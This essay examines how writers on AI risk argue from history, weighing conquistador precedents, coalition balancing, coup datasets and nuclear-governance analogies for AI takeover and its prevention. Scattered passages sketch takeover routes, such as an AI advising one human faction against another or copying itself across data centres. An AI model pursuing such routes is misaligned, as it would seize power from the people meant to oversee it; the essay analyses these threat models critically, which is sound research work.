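Writers on AI risk also argue from diplomatic and military history, usually on blogs and forums without peer review. One of their main questions is whether an AI system could take control of the world against human wishes, known as AI takeover. Since this has never happened, they look to human conquests. Some are alarmed that small forces have toppled large empires. Others are reassured that coalitions have brought conquerors down, and expect rivals to stop a dominant AI, or the company that owns it, in the same way. Both sides have to choose which cases to cite and which historians to rely on.

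### Three conquerors out of three

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place, quarrels internally and has only a modest lead in technology and cunning. An AI might therefore not need godlike technology to take over the world.

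He was answering people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. A single genuine counterexample is enough to refute a claim that strong, so choosing one for its outcome does no harm. He also said that he was not a historian, that he had read only Wikipedia articles, and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

But he also concluded that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people think. That is a claim about likelihood, so it matters how many small forces tried something similar and failed.

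Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He argued that the successes of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso could hardly be a coincidence, since all three came from one small corner of Europe within a few decades, and that the conquistadors had not failed many times and succeeded only a few. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to conquer. He also described a small test in which he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a third similar case, and went looking for it. He found Afonso, whom he had never heard of before that morning.

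The clustering is a fair argument against the idea that three geniuses happened to be born at about the same time, and it suggests that Spain and Portugal shared some advantage. Looking for another success is a much weaker test. Successful conquerors have long encyclopedia entries, so a search will probably find one whether there were five failures or fifty. The three cases are also not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

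### Disease, disarray and local allies

Readers of the essay mostly attacked its explanation of the conquests. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Asia destroyed the American empires, and that Spanish technology and strategy mattered much less. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans were already resistant to the diseases that killed so many Native Americans.

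Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if it had cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90 per cent, the Spanish would still have faced odds of about 1,000 to one instead of 10,000 to one. Barnett answered that losing 90 per cent of its people does more than shrink a society, because its chain of command also collapses, and in the Inca case a civil war broke out as well. He thought the essay's thesis had shrunk to the claim that a well-organized group can take over a society in complete disarray.

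Kokotajlo partly accepted this at first. He added a caveat to the essay that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but argued that such times are common. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

Kokotajlo's best argument was about timing. Cortés had entered the capital and taken the emperor Moctezuma captive before smallpox reached the city. Kokotajlo also thought that about half the population had died by the time of the conquest, not 90 per cent, which made the epidemic comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He suggested checking whether small groups of outsiders had seized European states after that plague, and predicted that they mostly had not. This was a good test because it could turn up evidence against his own view. One possible counterexample is the Ottomans, who gained their first lasting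 foothold in Europe at Gallipoli in 1354, a few years after plague had reached the Byzantine Empire and while its rulers were fighting a civil war. But the Ottomans were far more than a small band of adventurers, and a single case is weak evidence.

Local allies also make it unclear whose conquest it was. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors made the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards were at most roughly one in a hundred of the attackers. Most of the others came from cities that hated Aztec rule, above all Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo treats the alliance as evidence of Spanish diplomatic skill, and he imagines an AI winning in a similar way, by advising one human faction against another. That is a reasonable use of the case, since the Spanish did end up in charge. But the force of 500 won by joining a rebellion, or perhaps starting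 one, and then betraying its partners, rather than by defeating an empire of millions alone.

### Reading Prescott or reading Restall

Kokotajlo prepared for his further reading more carefully than most of the scholars Møller examined. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he listed what he expected to find, with probabilities, before he had finished the first book, so that he could not decide afterwards that the facts had supported him all along. For example, he put the probability at 80 per cent that he would conclude Cortés would have had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without the disease.

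He judged that this and most of his other predictions had come true. The Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs, whereas Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out. His essay had attributed the conquests to technology combined with superior diplomatic and strategic cunning. The prediction closest to its main idea was that the Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning. After reading about Mexico, he marked that prediction as "unclear", and he was surprised at how good their intelligence about Cortés had been. He graded his own predictions, and a reader noted that the criteria for judging them were vague.

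Kokotajlo's source was William Prescott's 1840s history of the two conquests, which Wikipedia had recommended. A commenter suggested more recent books, among them Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019). Kokotajlo said he looked forward to reading them, but from the excerpts the commenter had posted, he thought they were arguably more tendentious than Prescott, who was at least mainly trying to recount events. The commenter replied that any recounting involves selection, and that the newer historians are open about theirs. The exchange is an example of the attraction Lustick described, because Prescott's narrative of bold commanders outwitting emperors matched Kokotajlo's thesis and looked to him like plain reporting.

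Prescott relied heavily on Cortés's letters and other Spanish chronicles. Restall, a historian of colonial Latin America who also works from documents in native languages, stresses that conquistadors wrote reports to the Crown to win rewards, so they had reason to exaggerate their own deeds and leave out their allies. He also argues that Cortés's famous tactics were mostly routine, because Spaniards had been seizing local rulers and recruiting one group against another since their first decades in the Caribbean. He attributes the outcome in Mexico mainly to disease and divisions among native peoples, and less to steel weapons. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, similarly blames reliance on Spanish sources for the picture of Cortés as the superior strategist, but gives more weight than Restall does to the psychological shock of Spanish weapons and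 disease.

The choice between Prescott and Restall affects the argument about timing. Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that Moctezuma went on governing for most of that period, and that the story of his surrender came from Cortés, who needed to show the king of Spain that Mexico had lawfully changed hands. If Restall is right, Cortés had achieved much less before the epidemic than Kokotajlo supposed. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses. Smallpox struck the city that autumn, killing Moctezuma's successor, and it fell the following August.

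Restall also has a thesis, since he is arguing against a popular legend, so quasi-triangulation would help here. Prescott and Restall agree that the Aztecs expelled Cortés, that the epidemic followed, and that he then returned with a very large native army. These facts are compatible with Kokotajlo's view that disease was not essential, but they give it little support.

Afonso's case matters more than the other two because disease played no part in it. Sharman, a political scientist, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the peoples of Asia and Africa before the industrial age. The Portuguese survived around the Indian Ocean because they wanted ports and sea lanes, which the great land empires cared little about, and deferred to rulers they could not beat. Kokotajlo does mention that Afonso wanted only ports, but he replied to Barnett that the numbers were still remarkable,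 especially at Malacca, a rich city-state that the Portuguese took outright.

He also wrote that by 1513 Afonso had completed his plan to take enough strategic ports to shut everyone else out of the trade. By that standard Afonso failed. In 1513 he attacked Aden, which controls the entrance to the Red Sea, and his men could not get over the walls. The Portuguese never held the city securely, and the spice trade through the Red Sea recovered. In 1940 the historian Frederic Lane showed that by about 1560 the Red Sea route carried as much pepper to the Mediterranean as it had before the Portuguese came. Afonso won an impressive chain of fortresses, but whether he counts as a third success depends on whether a coder judges him by those fortresses or by his plan.

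The essay's claim that the technological lead was small is also disputed. Another reader quoted a military historian who put Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in important respects such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations. On that view, a Roman legion could have done what Cortés did. If so, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence that a slight advantage is enough, and only the Portuguese case still supports that part of the argument.

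### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo was mistaken about the failures. Counting them requires writing down a rule before looking at results. One such rule could include every Spanish or Portuguese commander between 1500 and 1600 who set out with fewer than 2,000 European soldiers to take and hold land or a port from the people who controlled it. Historians have written about many failed attempts that meet this rule. David Weber covers the early disasters in Florida and the Carolinas in *The Spanish Frontier in North America* (1992), and Charles Hudson follows Hernando de Soto's march in *Knights of Spain, Warriors of the Sun* (1997). Inga Clendinnen describes the invasion of Yucatán in *Ambivalent Conquests* (1987). Robert Padden wrote in 1957 on Chile, Sanjay Subrahmanyam in 1993 on the Portuguese in Asia, and Malyn Newitt in 1995 on Mozambique.

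| Commander | Target | What happened | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Aden, 1513 | The assault failed at the walls | Subrahmanyam |
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | Native warriors drove his colonists off, and he died of a wound | Weber |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Carolina or Georgia coast, 1526 | About 150 of some 600 colonists got home | Weber |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | Four of about 300 men who marched inland reached Mexico | Weber |
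| Francisco de Montejo | Yucatán, 1527–35 | The Maya wore his force down and he withdrew | Clendinnen |
| Hernando de Soto | South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | He died, and about half his 600 or so men escaped | Hudson |
| Pedro de Valdivia | Southern Chile, 1550–53 | The Mapuche killed him, and later expelled the Spanish from most of the region | Padden |
| Francisco Barreto | The gold country of Mutapa, 1569–73 | He and most of his men died, largely of disease | Newitt |

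Two of these commanders had direct ties to the conquerors Kokotajlo cites. Narváez led the larger army that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés, and Soto was one of Pizarro's captains when they captured the Inca emperor. Soto had the same weapons and horses as Pizarro, more men, and the kind of experience that Kokotajlo thought decisive. Like Pizarro, he seized local leaders to make their people obey. In 1540 he seized a chief named Tascalusa, whose warriors ambushed the Spaniards in the town of Mabila and nearly destroyed them.

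Soto faced a different kind of opponent from Pizarro. He marched through dozens of separate chiefdoms, none of which could surrender on behalf of the others. Pizarro had met a single emperor who had just won a civil war, and whose officials kept obeying him after he was captured. The commenter who recommended Restall made a similar point about the Maya, who were divided into many small states and held out much longer than the Aztecs. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Comparing Pizarro with Soto suggests that the caveat Kokotajlo withdrew was worth keeping, perhaps in the more precise form that a small force did best against a centralized empire already in trouble.

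Suppose that a full search found four more failures, making twelve. The invented total shows what selection can do to a success rate.

| Cases counted (partly invented) | Successes | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| His three with twelve failures | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| The same, with six further successes | 9 | 21 | 43% |

If each expedition had an independent one-in-five chance of success, three in a row would succeed only once in 125 times. But among fifteen such expeditions, three or more would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Three successes in fifteen are what one would expect, but they seem to need a special explanation when a reader sees only those three.

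The third row is there because adding only failures is as unfair as leaving them out. Kokotajlo correctly mentioned dozens of lesser conquerors who did well. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, for example, conquered the Muisca of highland Colombia in 1537–38 with fewer than 200 men, the survivors of a force about four times as large. A full count under the rule would include him and many others, and nobody knows whether the share of successes would be nearer 20 per cent or 50. Kokotajlo could also reject the rule and count only attacks on great empires. That choice is defensible, but it leaves two clear successes in two attempts, plus an argument about what happened in Asia, and two cases from the same generation of Spaniards cannot establish a rate.

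Few writers on AI have tried to assemble a reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for the risks of superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt. He thought they had been neglected largely because people feel that superhuman AI would be unprecedented.

Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that a small force must lose, and even a one-in-five success rate would refute that view. Such a rate would also be frightening if it applied to AI systems trying to seize power. But the full list removes the impression that small, well-equipped and cunning forces normally win.

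### Coalitions against a dominant AI

Writers who are less worried about a single AI taking control often appeal to the balance of power. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) asks whether the future will have one all-powerful AI or many of roughly equal strength, and leans towards many. Most of his reasons are technical. A self-improving AI would have to pull ahead faster than its rivals could catch up, and he notes that training a successor now seems to take three to six months, which leaves time for few rounds of improvement in a close race.

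The leader could still grow a little faster than everyone else until it can overwhelm them. Millidge argues that coalitions could prevent this, and his main evidence is strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps pulling further ahead and wins, but weaker human players notice the threat and ally, and the game tends to settle into two large alliances of nearly equal strength. A leading AI might likewise beat any one rival but not several at once.

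Millidge's argument is stronger because it includes a comparison. The rules are the same in both kinds of game and only the opponents change, so the difference probably comes from people who understand the danger. But the comparison rests on his impression of how games usually go, which he says varies a great deal. Games are also a selected sample of contests. Players start with similar resources and can talk instantly, and, as he points out, designers penalize rapid expansion to stop one player from getting too far ahead.

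Millidge discusses the history in a footnote, where he suggests that coalitions became the main obstacle to world domination in about the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when European states could run large empires without falling apart and mostly had one another to fear. He adds that the effect was weaker in history than in games, because communication was slow and rulers cared about things other than relative power. These reservations are sensible, but his argument still depends heavily on the choice of period, because balance-of-power theory looks best in Europe in those centuries. During the same two centuries, the Qing dynasty conquered China and much of Inner Asia, and the Mughal emperors came to rule most of India.

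Another essay, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, discusses a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and two people at the AI company Anthropic over whether a single firm might come to dominate. The essay defines an AI hegemon as an entity that uses superintelligence to gain so much power that no coalition can constrain it. A firm or government becomes one if it is self-sustaining before others can recognize the threat, organize and respond. The essay's historical evidence is that would-be hegemons, such as Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, did well at first by moving quickly but typically failed once they slowed down and their enemies had time to combine.

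All three lost, and the essay names no state that made a similar bid and won. The omission is easy to miss because people remember a failed conqueror as a would-be hegemon but usually call a successful one the founder of an empire. The next table adds four conquerors who succeeded, each against an alliance.

| Bid for dominance | Alliance against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's France | Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and others | Defeated |
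| Nazi Germany | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and others | Defeated |
| Imperial Japan | China, the United States, Britain and others | Defeated |
| Rome in Italy | Samnites, Etruscans, Umbrians and Gauls, beaten in 295 BCE | Ruled Italy, then the Mediterranean |
| Qin in China | Several coalitions of its rivals | Conquered them all |
| Qing in China | Rebel generals and the rulers of Taiwan in the 1670s | Ruled China until 1912 |
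| East India Company | The Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad in 1780 | Dominated India |

Adding these four cases changes the record from three failures out of three to three out of seven. They were not chosen by any stated rule, so the new figure is no better as an estimate than the old one, but they do test the essay's explanation that time favours the coalition. Qin supports this explanation because it conquered its last rivals in under ten years. Rome and the East India Company do not fit it because they expanded slowly. Rome took well over a century to go from controlling central Italy to controlling the Mediterranean, and the Company took about ninety years to go from its first great victory in Bengal to annexing the Punjab. The Company's enemies had plenty of time to recognize the danger and did form an alliance, but the Company broke it by making separate terms with Hyderabad and the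 Marathas. It later fought Mysore again with both of them on its side.

The Company is an especially awkward omission from an argument about whether one firm could become too powerful, because it was a firm.

The essay also presents the United States and the Soviet Union, the author's favourite example of a successful coalition, as ideological enemies who overcame their differences once Germany became threatening enough. But Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and supplied him with grain and oil until Germany invaded in June 1941. The United States was helping Britain and preparing for war, but it entered the fighting only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war. Hitler's invasion and declaration of war did much to create the coalition that defeated him, and a more patient aggressor might have faced a smaller one.

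Nobody has ever conquered the world, and a defender could point out that the essay is about global takeover. But this does not show that coalitions are the reason. Many empires stopped growing because of distance, disease or quarrels over the succession, and Millidge himself thinks that internal problems were the main limit on their growth before the seventeenth century.

Present-day events are also hard to code as balancing or not. The author sees the first signs of a coalition in a price war started by Meta and in rival companies' joint support for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. But firms in any industry cut prices against a successful competitor, so counting a price war as balancing risks mistaking ordinary competition for resistance to a hegemon. If superintelligence arrives quickly, the author still expects the United States to become the hegemon before others can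 respond.

### Miller's catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller, is the largest collection of this kind. It lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases from history, biology or business where something similar has already caused harm. The section on takeover has about fifteen entries, including Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within days of his dismissal.

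Napoleon is also used as an example of how hard it is to stop an unusually capable strategist, since only an enormous coalition could dislodge him. His career therefore supports both sides, because writers can count it as either a reassuring failed bid for power or an alarming near miss without getting any facts wrong.

Miller acknowledges that he chose cases because the harm occurred. He argues that people dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fantasy, and he wants to show that the worries match failures that have happened before. For that purpose, he doesn't need to count the cases in which no harm occurred. If someone says that a small, disciplined faction could never take over a large country, the Bolsheviks are a sufficient counterexample, even if other factions failed. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a related distinction in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.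 He says that stories are good for conveying what a risk would look like but bad for predicting, because most are far too specific to be probable.

If the aim is only to show that something is possible, though, a few well-documented cases are enough, and their accuracy matters more than their number. Miller's reference list consists mostly of papers on AI and contains no works of history, so a reader cannot tell which historians' accounts of Cortés or the Manchu conquest he used. He wrote the essay with extensive help from AI systems, which makes the origin of each story even harder to trace. A reader checked one of them, the tale of a Soviet factory that met its production target by making useless giant nails, and found that it seems to come from a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Miller replied that he had heard the example many times as an economist, but repetition can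 also preserve errors, as it did when mapmakers kept copying the nonexistent Mountains of Kong.

Miller's essay also goes beyond arguing that a takeover is possible and makes claims about how often the weaker side loses. He opens his chapters by calling the risk "significant" and concludes that humanity is taking up a position that history has shown to be fatal "again and again". Another reader objected that bodies usually defeat cancers and parasites, and that most governments are not under the control of their own national guard. Miller agreed that the article would have been stronger with successful defences in it. He was right to concede this, and including them would have changed the substance of the argument as well as its tone. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in 1917, but communist risings in Berlin and Munich in 1919 lasted days or weeks before troops crushed them, and the Hungarian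 communists who took power that year held it for 133 days.

Other scholars have already counted the cases for one of his types, the seizure of a state by a small group from within. In 2011, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published a dataset of every coup attempt they could identify between 1950 and 2010. They found 457, of which 227 succeeded. A success rate of about half is still worrying, and a warning that cited it would be harder to dismiss than one that cited the Bolsheviks. The dataset leaves out plots that the conspirators abandoned or the police broke up before anyone acted, but readers know what Powell and Thyne counted and can argue about it.

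## When can a historical analogy support a claim about AI?

Powell and Thyne's count gives a success rate for coups by soldiers and officials, who needed other people to obey their orders. Applying that rate to an AI system requires arguing that whatever made half of those coups succeed would also work for the AI. Adding more coups to the dataset won't settle whether it would.

An argument from historical analogy has to establish four things:

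1. In the past cases, one thing led to another.
2. A particular cause connected them.
3. The same cause is present in the new case.
4. Nothing about the new case stops that cause from having its usual effect.

Choosing cases or historians badly can distort an account of what happened and why, but a writer who gets the history right may still be wrong about the new case. For example, someone who reasoned only from a whale's fishlike shape would expect it to breathe under water. Fish breathe under water because they have gills, and an animal's shape is a poor guide to whether it has them.

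In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of any two things into those they share, those they don't, and those nobody has checked yet. People use analogies to guess at features in the third group, which includes most of what they want to know about a future AI system that could seize power.

An estimate of whether rivals could stop a dominant AI can depend more on whether they would have enough warning than on the exact historical success rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that coalitions stop a would-be hegemon 70 per cent of the time when rivals have enough warning and 20 per cent of the time when they don't. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that the AI's rivals would have enough warning should put the chance of stopping it at 65 per cent. A reader who is only 20 per cent sure should put it at 30 per cent. If historians then corrected the 70 per cent to 60, a reader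 who thinks enough warning is as likely as not would lower the estimate only from 45 per cent to 40.

### Would anyone balance against an AI in time?

The hope that coalitions would stop a dominant AI depends on whether the conditions that made balancing work among states also hold for AI. Balancing relied on at least three conditions: states grew slowly, they could see one another arm, and nobody could copy their strength.

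Slow growth gave coalitions time to fail and try again. Austria lost four wars to France between 1792 and 1809 and could still join the coalition that beat Napoleon in 1813. It waited to join until August, eight months after the remains of his army had left Russia. Millidge estimated that training a successor to a leading AI model takes three to six months, so a developer could train one or two successors in eight months.

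Chips, power stations and data centres take years to build, which limits how fast any leader can pull away, so one can argue that AI meets this condition. The usual reply is that better software makes existing chips more productive almost at once, and that an AI improving its own software would not have to wait for construction. A first defeat might also be final, leaving rivals without the second chance that Austria had.

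Visibility is harder to judge. Governments could watch armies and shipyards, though they often misread what they saw. In the naval panic of 1909, for example, the British greatly overestimated how many battleships Germany would soon have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) treats the supply chain for advanced chips, which a few firms dominate, as the closest equivalent for AI. Mauricio Baker, whose work the paper covers, thinks that monitoring chips could make AI treaties about as checkable as nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods early enough. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A government that found every data centre would still not know what the models inside could do.

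If AI systems are easy to copy, one developer is less likely to stay ahead, but a dangerous system is harder to contain once it is loose. Prussia needed years to rebuild its army after 1807, but a rival that stole a leading model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could catch up much faster. Wohlforth and colleagues counted copying the leader as a form of balancing, so on their definition easy copying would help the coalition. But an AI that could copy itself could also expand as fast as it obtained chips, and destroying one data centre would not defeat it.

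Waltz's theory is about states with no government above them, whereas an AI company has one that can inspect, tax or close it. This makes a company easier to stop than Napoleon was, if its government wants to stop it. Levy and Thompson also found that great powers seldom combined against the leading sea power, which wanted markets more than the other powers' territory. A company that sells useful AI to everyone looks more like a sea power than a land power, so its customers may prefer to trade with it until it is too late to resist.

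I don't think any of this is decisive, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Two people who agree about every coalition since 1495 can still disagree about AI if one expects rivals to have years of warning and the other expects weeks.

### Korea, Vietnam and the swine flu

Research on foreign policy suggests that people seldom test an analogy this way. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that decision-makers learn mostly from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from wars that affected their own country. They notice what happened more than why it happened. If a government stood firm and peace held, they credit firmness, even if the other side had never planned to attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) describes such experience as "a very small historical sample".

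Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010) summarizes a related complaint by the historian Ernest May, that policymakers seize the first analogy that comes to mind and ignore how it differs from the present situation. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then to list the likenesses and differences of any analogy that comes up before discussing what to do.

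One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests suggested a virus related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. Alarmed by the likeness, President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country. But the 1976 outbreak had killed one person and had not spread beyond the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. By then about 40 million people had received it.

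Listing differences would have suggested making the vaccine, storing it, and waiting to see whether the virus spread, though it would not have proved that the vaccine was unnecessary. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what evidence would change people's minds, a question that Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had put to the government's advisers at the time.

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) studied the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965. Lyndon Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with the Korean War, in which the United States had stopped a communist north from conquering the south. Khong argued that they used the comparison to think as well as to persuade. In his account, it helped them define the situation, judge the stakes and choose a response. It also shaped their views on whether each option would work, whether it was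 right and what might go wrong.

Khong argues that the Korean analogy explains the form of the Vietnam War as well as the decision to fight it. China entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces advanced towards its border. Johnson's advisers wanted to avoid a repeat, so they favoured gradual bombing over the heavier attacks that military leaders wanted. They might have feared China for other reasons, since Beijing was issuing warnings and had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. But officials also referred to Korea in private memos and meetings, which is hard to explain if the comparison was only for the public.

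George Ball, the under secretary of state, had set out the differences between Korea and Vietnam in a memo in October 1964. South Korea had had a stable government, a population willing to fight and the backing of the United Nations, and its war had begun when an army crossed a border. South Vietnam had weak governments, an exhausted population and a rebellion that the north supported by slow infiltration. In Korea, American firepower could also hold a front line that ran from sea to sea across a peninsula. South Vietnam had a long land border with Laos and Cambodia, so it lacked the geography that had made American firepower succeed in Korea. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) reports that when Clark Clifford became secretary of defense in 1968, nobody could explain the strategy to him.

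This episode exposes a weakness in the method of listing differences, because Ball and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, each used it against the analogy he disliked. Ball preferred to compare Vietnam with France's defeat there in 1954. Bundy answered in June 1965 with his own list of differences and concluded that the French and American situations were not fundamentally alike. Cusack and colleagues made the same mistake when they rechecked only the entries that went against them.

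### Possible, likely or advisable

Matthew Barnett, who had questioned Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, argued in 2024 that writers on AI risk should mostly stop relying on analogies. He accepted that an analogy can explain an idea or convey a picture, but he objected to treating the picture as evidence about how real AI systems will behave. He thought people often chose analogies for the feeling they evoke. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might maul its owner as an adult, and Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever.

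Barnett's question is a good one, because the comparison gives no reason to favour the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example shows that good behaviour in training may not last, but not how often that will happen. For that, Barnett wanted detailed arguments about how developers train AI and how people will use it. He said that writers who use past cases to estimate a rate should search for every relevant example, whether or not it suits the picture they prefer.

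Historical analogies support three different kinds of claim, and the same biased selection can ruin one of them while leaving another unharmed.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Selection that does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | One sound case | Relying on a historian whose account of that case is wrong |
| Something is likely | The full set of comparable cases | Choosing cases by how they ended |
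| A policy is advisable | Places where the policy worked and places where it failed | Studying only the successes, or only one technology |

A claim that something is possible can hold up even when the cases chosen to support it are very unrepresentative. Cortés's conquest refutes the claim that a small force can never take over an empire, however many other expeditions failed. But it removes only that objection to AI takeover, and doubts about whether an AI could hold territory or recruit allies need a separate answer.

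A claim about how likely an outcome is must count the cases that went the other way, and writers who offer reassurance about AI also leave these out. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven great changes, including the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet. It concludes that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break that escapes all control, because societies eventually absorbed every one of these shocks into new institutions. The paper states no rule for choosing the seven, and whether a shock was absorbed depends on which society the reader considers. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, plants, animals and diseases after 1492, which European states absorbed very well but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive.

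If a past technological change had destroyed every human society, nobody would be here to add it to such a list. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though it is still some evidence that large technological changes do not usually cause extinction.

Some of Barnett's readers defended analogies. One replied that Barnett's alternative, a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", also rested on intuition, and that an analogy at least makes the argument clear. Another suggested that writers should pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain where AI falls between the two. That seems better than giving up analogies, because a writer who compares AI to both a chimpanzee and a golden retriever has to explain what would make it more like one than the other. The explanation will be about training, which is what Barnett wanted people to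 discuss.

### Borrowing policies from the bomb

Many writers on AI use history to recommend policies, often the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz searched for studies that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain for insights about governing AI. She found 43 and sorted them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | An example of a lesson |
|---|---|
| Early development of a new technology | Spies got through the secrecy around the first atomic bombs, so developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a long lead |
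| International security and strategy | Rival powers might deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects |
| International institutions and agreements | An AI agency could set standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials |
| Safety rules within a country | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set level before they proceed |

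Critics often object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for such lessons to transfer, because AI is mostly software, private companies dominate it, and it has uses throughout the economy. Hatz answers that the comparison is useful even without a close likeness. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for deterrence and arms control, provides warnings about what will not work, and makes bold proposals respectable, because governments have seriously considered equally bold ones before.

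She is right about the vocabulary and the bold proposals, but neither is evidence that a policy would succeed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, has deliberately tried to use history this way. At a 2024 workshop that RAND (2025) describes, participants imagined a desirable future with AI and worked backwards to the steps that might lead there, using history to help them imagine changes that large. This is a reasonable way to come up with ideas, but the ideas then need testing.

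Warnings, by contrast, depend on how similar the historical case is to AI. The best-known one comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. To conclude that a similar plan for AI would fail, a writer has to know why this one did. Hatz's sources suggest several reasons: the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. A single failure is not enough to determine which of these mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the researchers she reviews, acknowledge the problem of having only one case.

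Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But that lesson comes mostly from studying AI. Inspectors can count uranium more easily than copies of a program, and researchers could work that out without knowing how the IAEA began.

The 43 studies in her review show how people use the nuclear analogy, but the way she selected them means they cannot show how often it helps. She excluded work that made no explicit recommendations for AI and work that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory. Those are sensible rules for a review of lessons, but they would leave out researchers who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

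The choice of historical explanation matters here as much as it did for 1914. Several of the studies contrast the lack of agreement about AI risks with a supposedly united response to Hiroshima. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support this criticism, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain, France and China followed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Hatz's review includes another explanation, that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Someone who accepts the first explanation will expect an AI disaster to bring governments together, while someone who accepts the second will expect little cooperation, even after a disaster, until the leading AI powers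 feel equally vulnerable.

Comparing several technologies reduces dependence on a single story. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer says he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another. Neither criterion depends on how well each technology was governed, and the four include both successes and failures. American export controls on encryption, for instance, hurt American firms and weakened security without keeping strong encryption from determined users.

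In Vermeer's view, governments can learn from nuclear controls if AI poses grave risks, needs great resources and depends on physical assets they can monitor. If AI poses little risk, they can learn from the internet, where private bodies set the standards. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering is a better guide, and governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls. Because Vermeer states these conditions, readers can see what they must find out about AI before using an analogy. But four cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary. Nuclear technology combined serious risks, military uses, high costs and controllable materials, so nobody can tell from it alone whether three of the four would have been enough.

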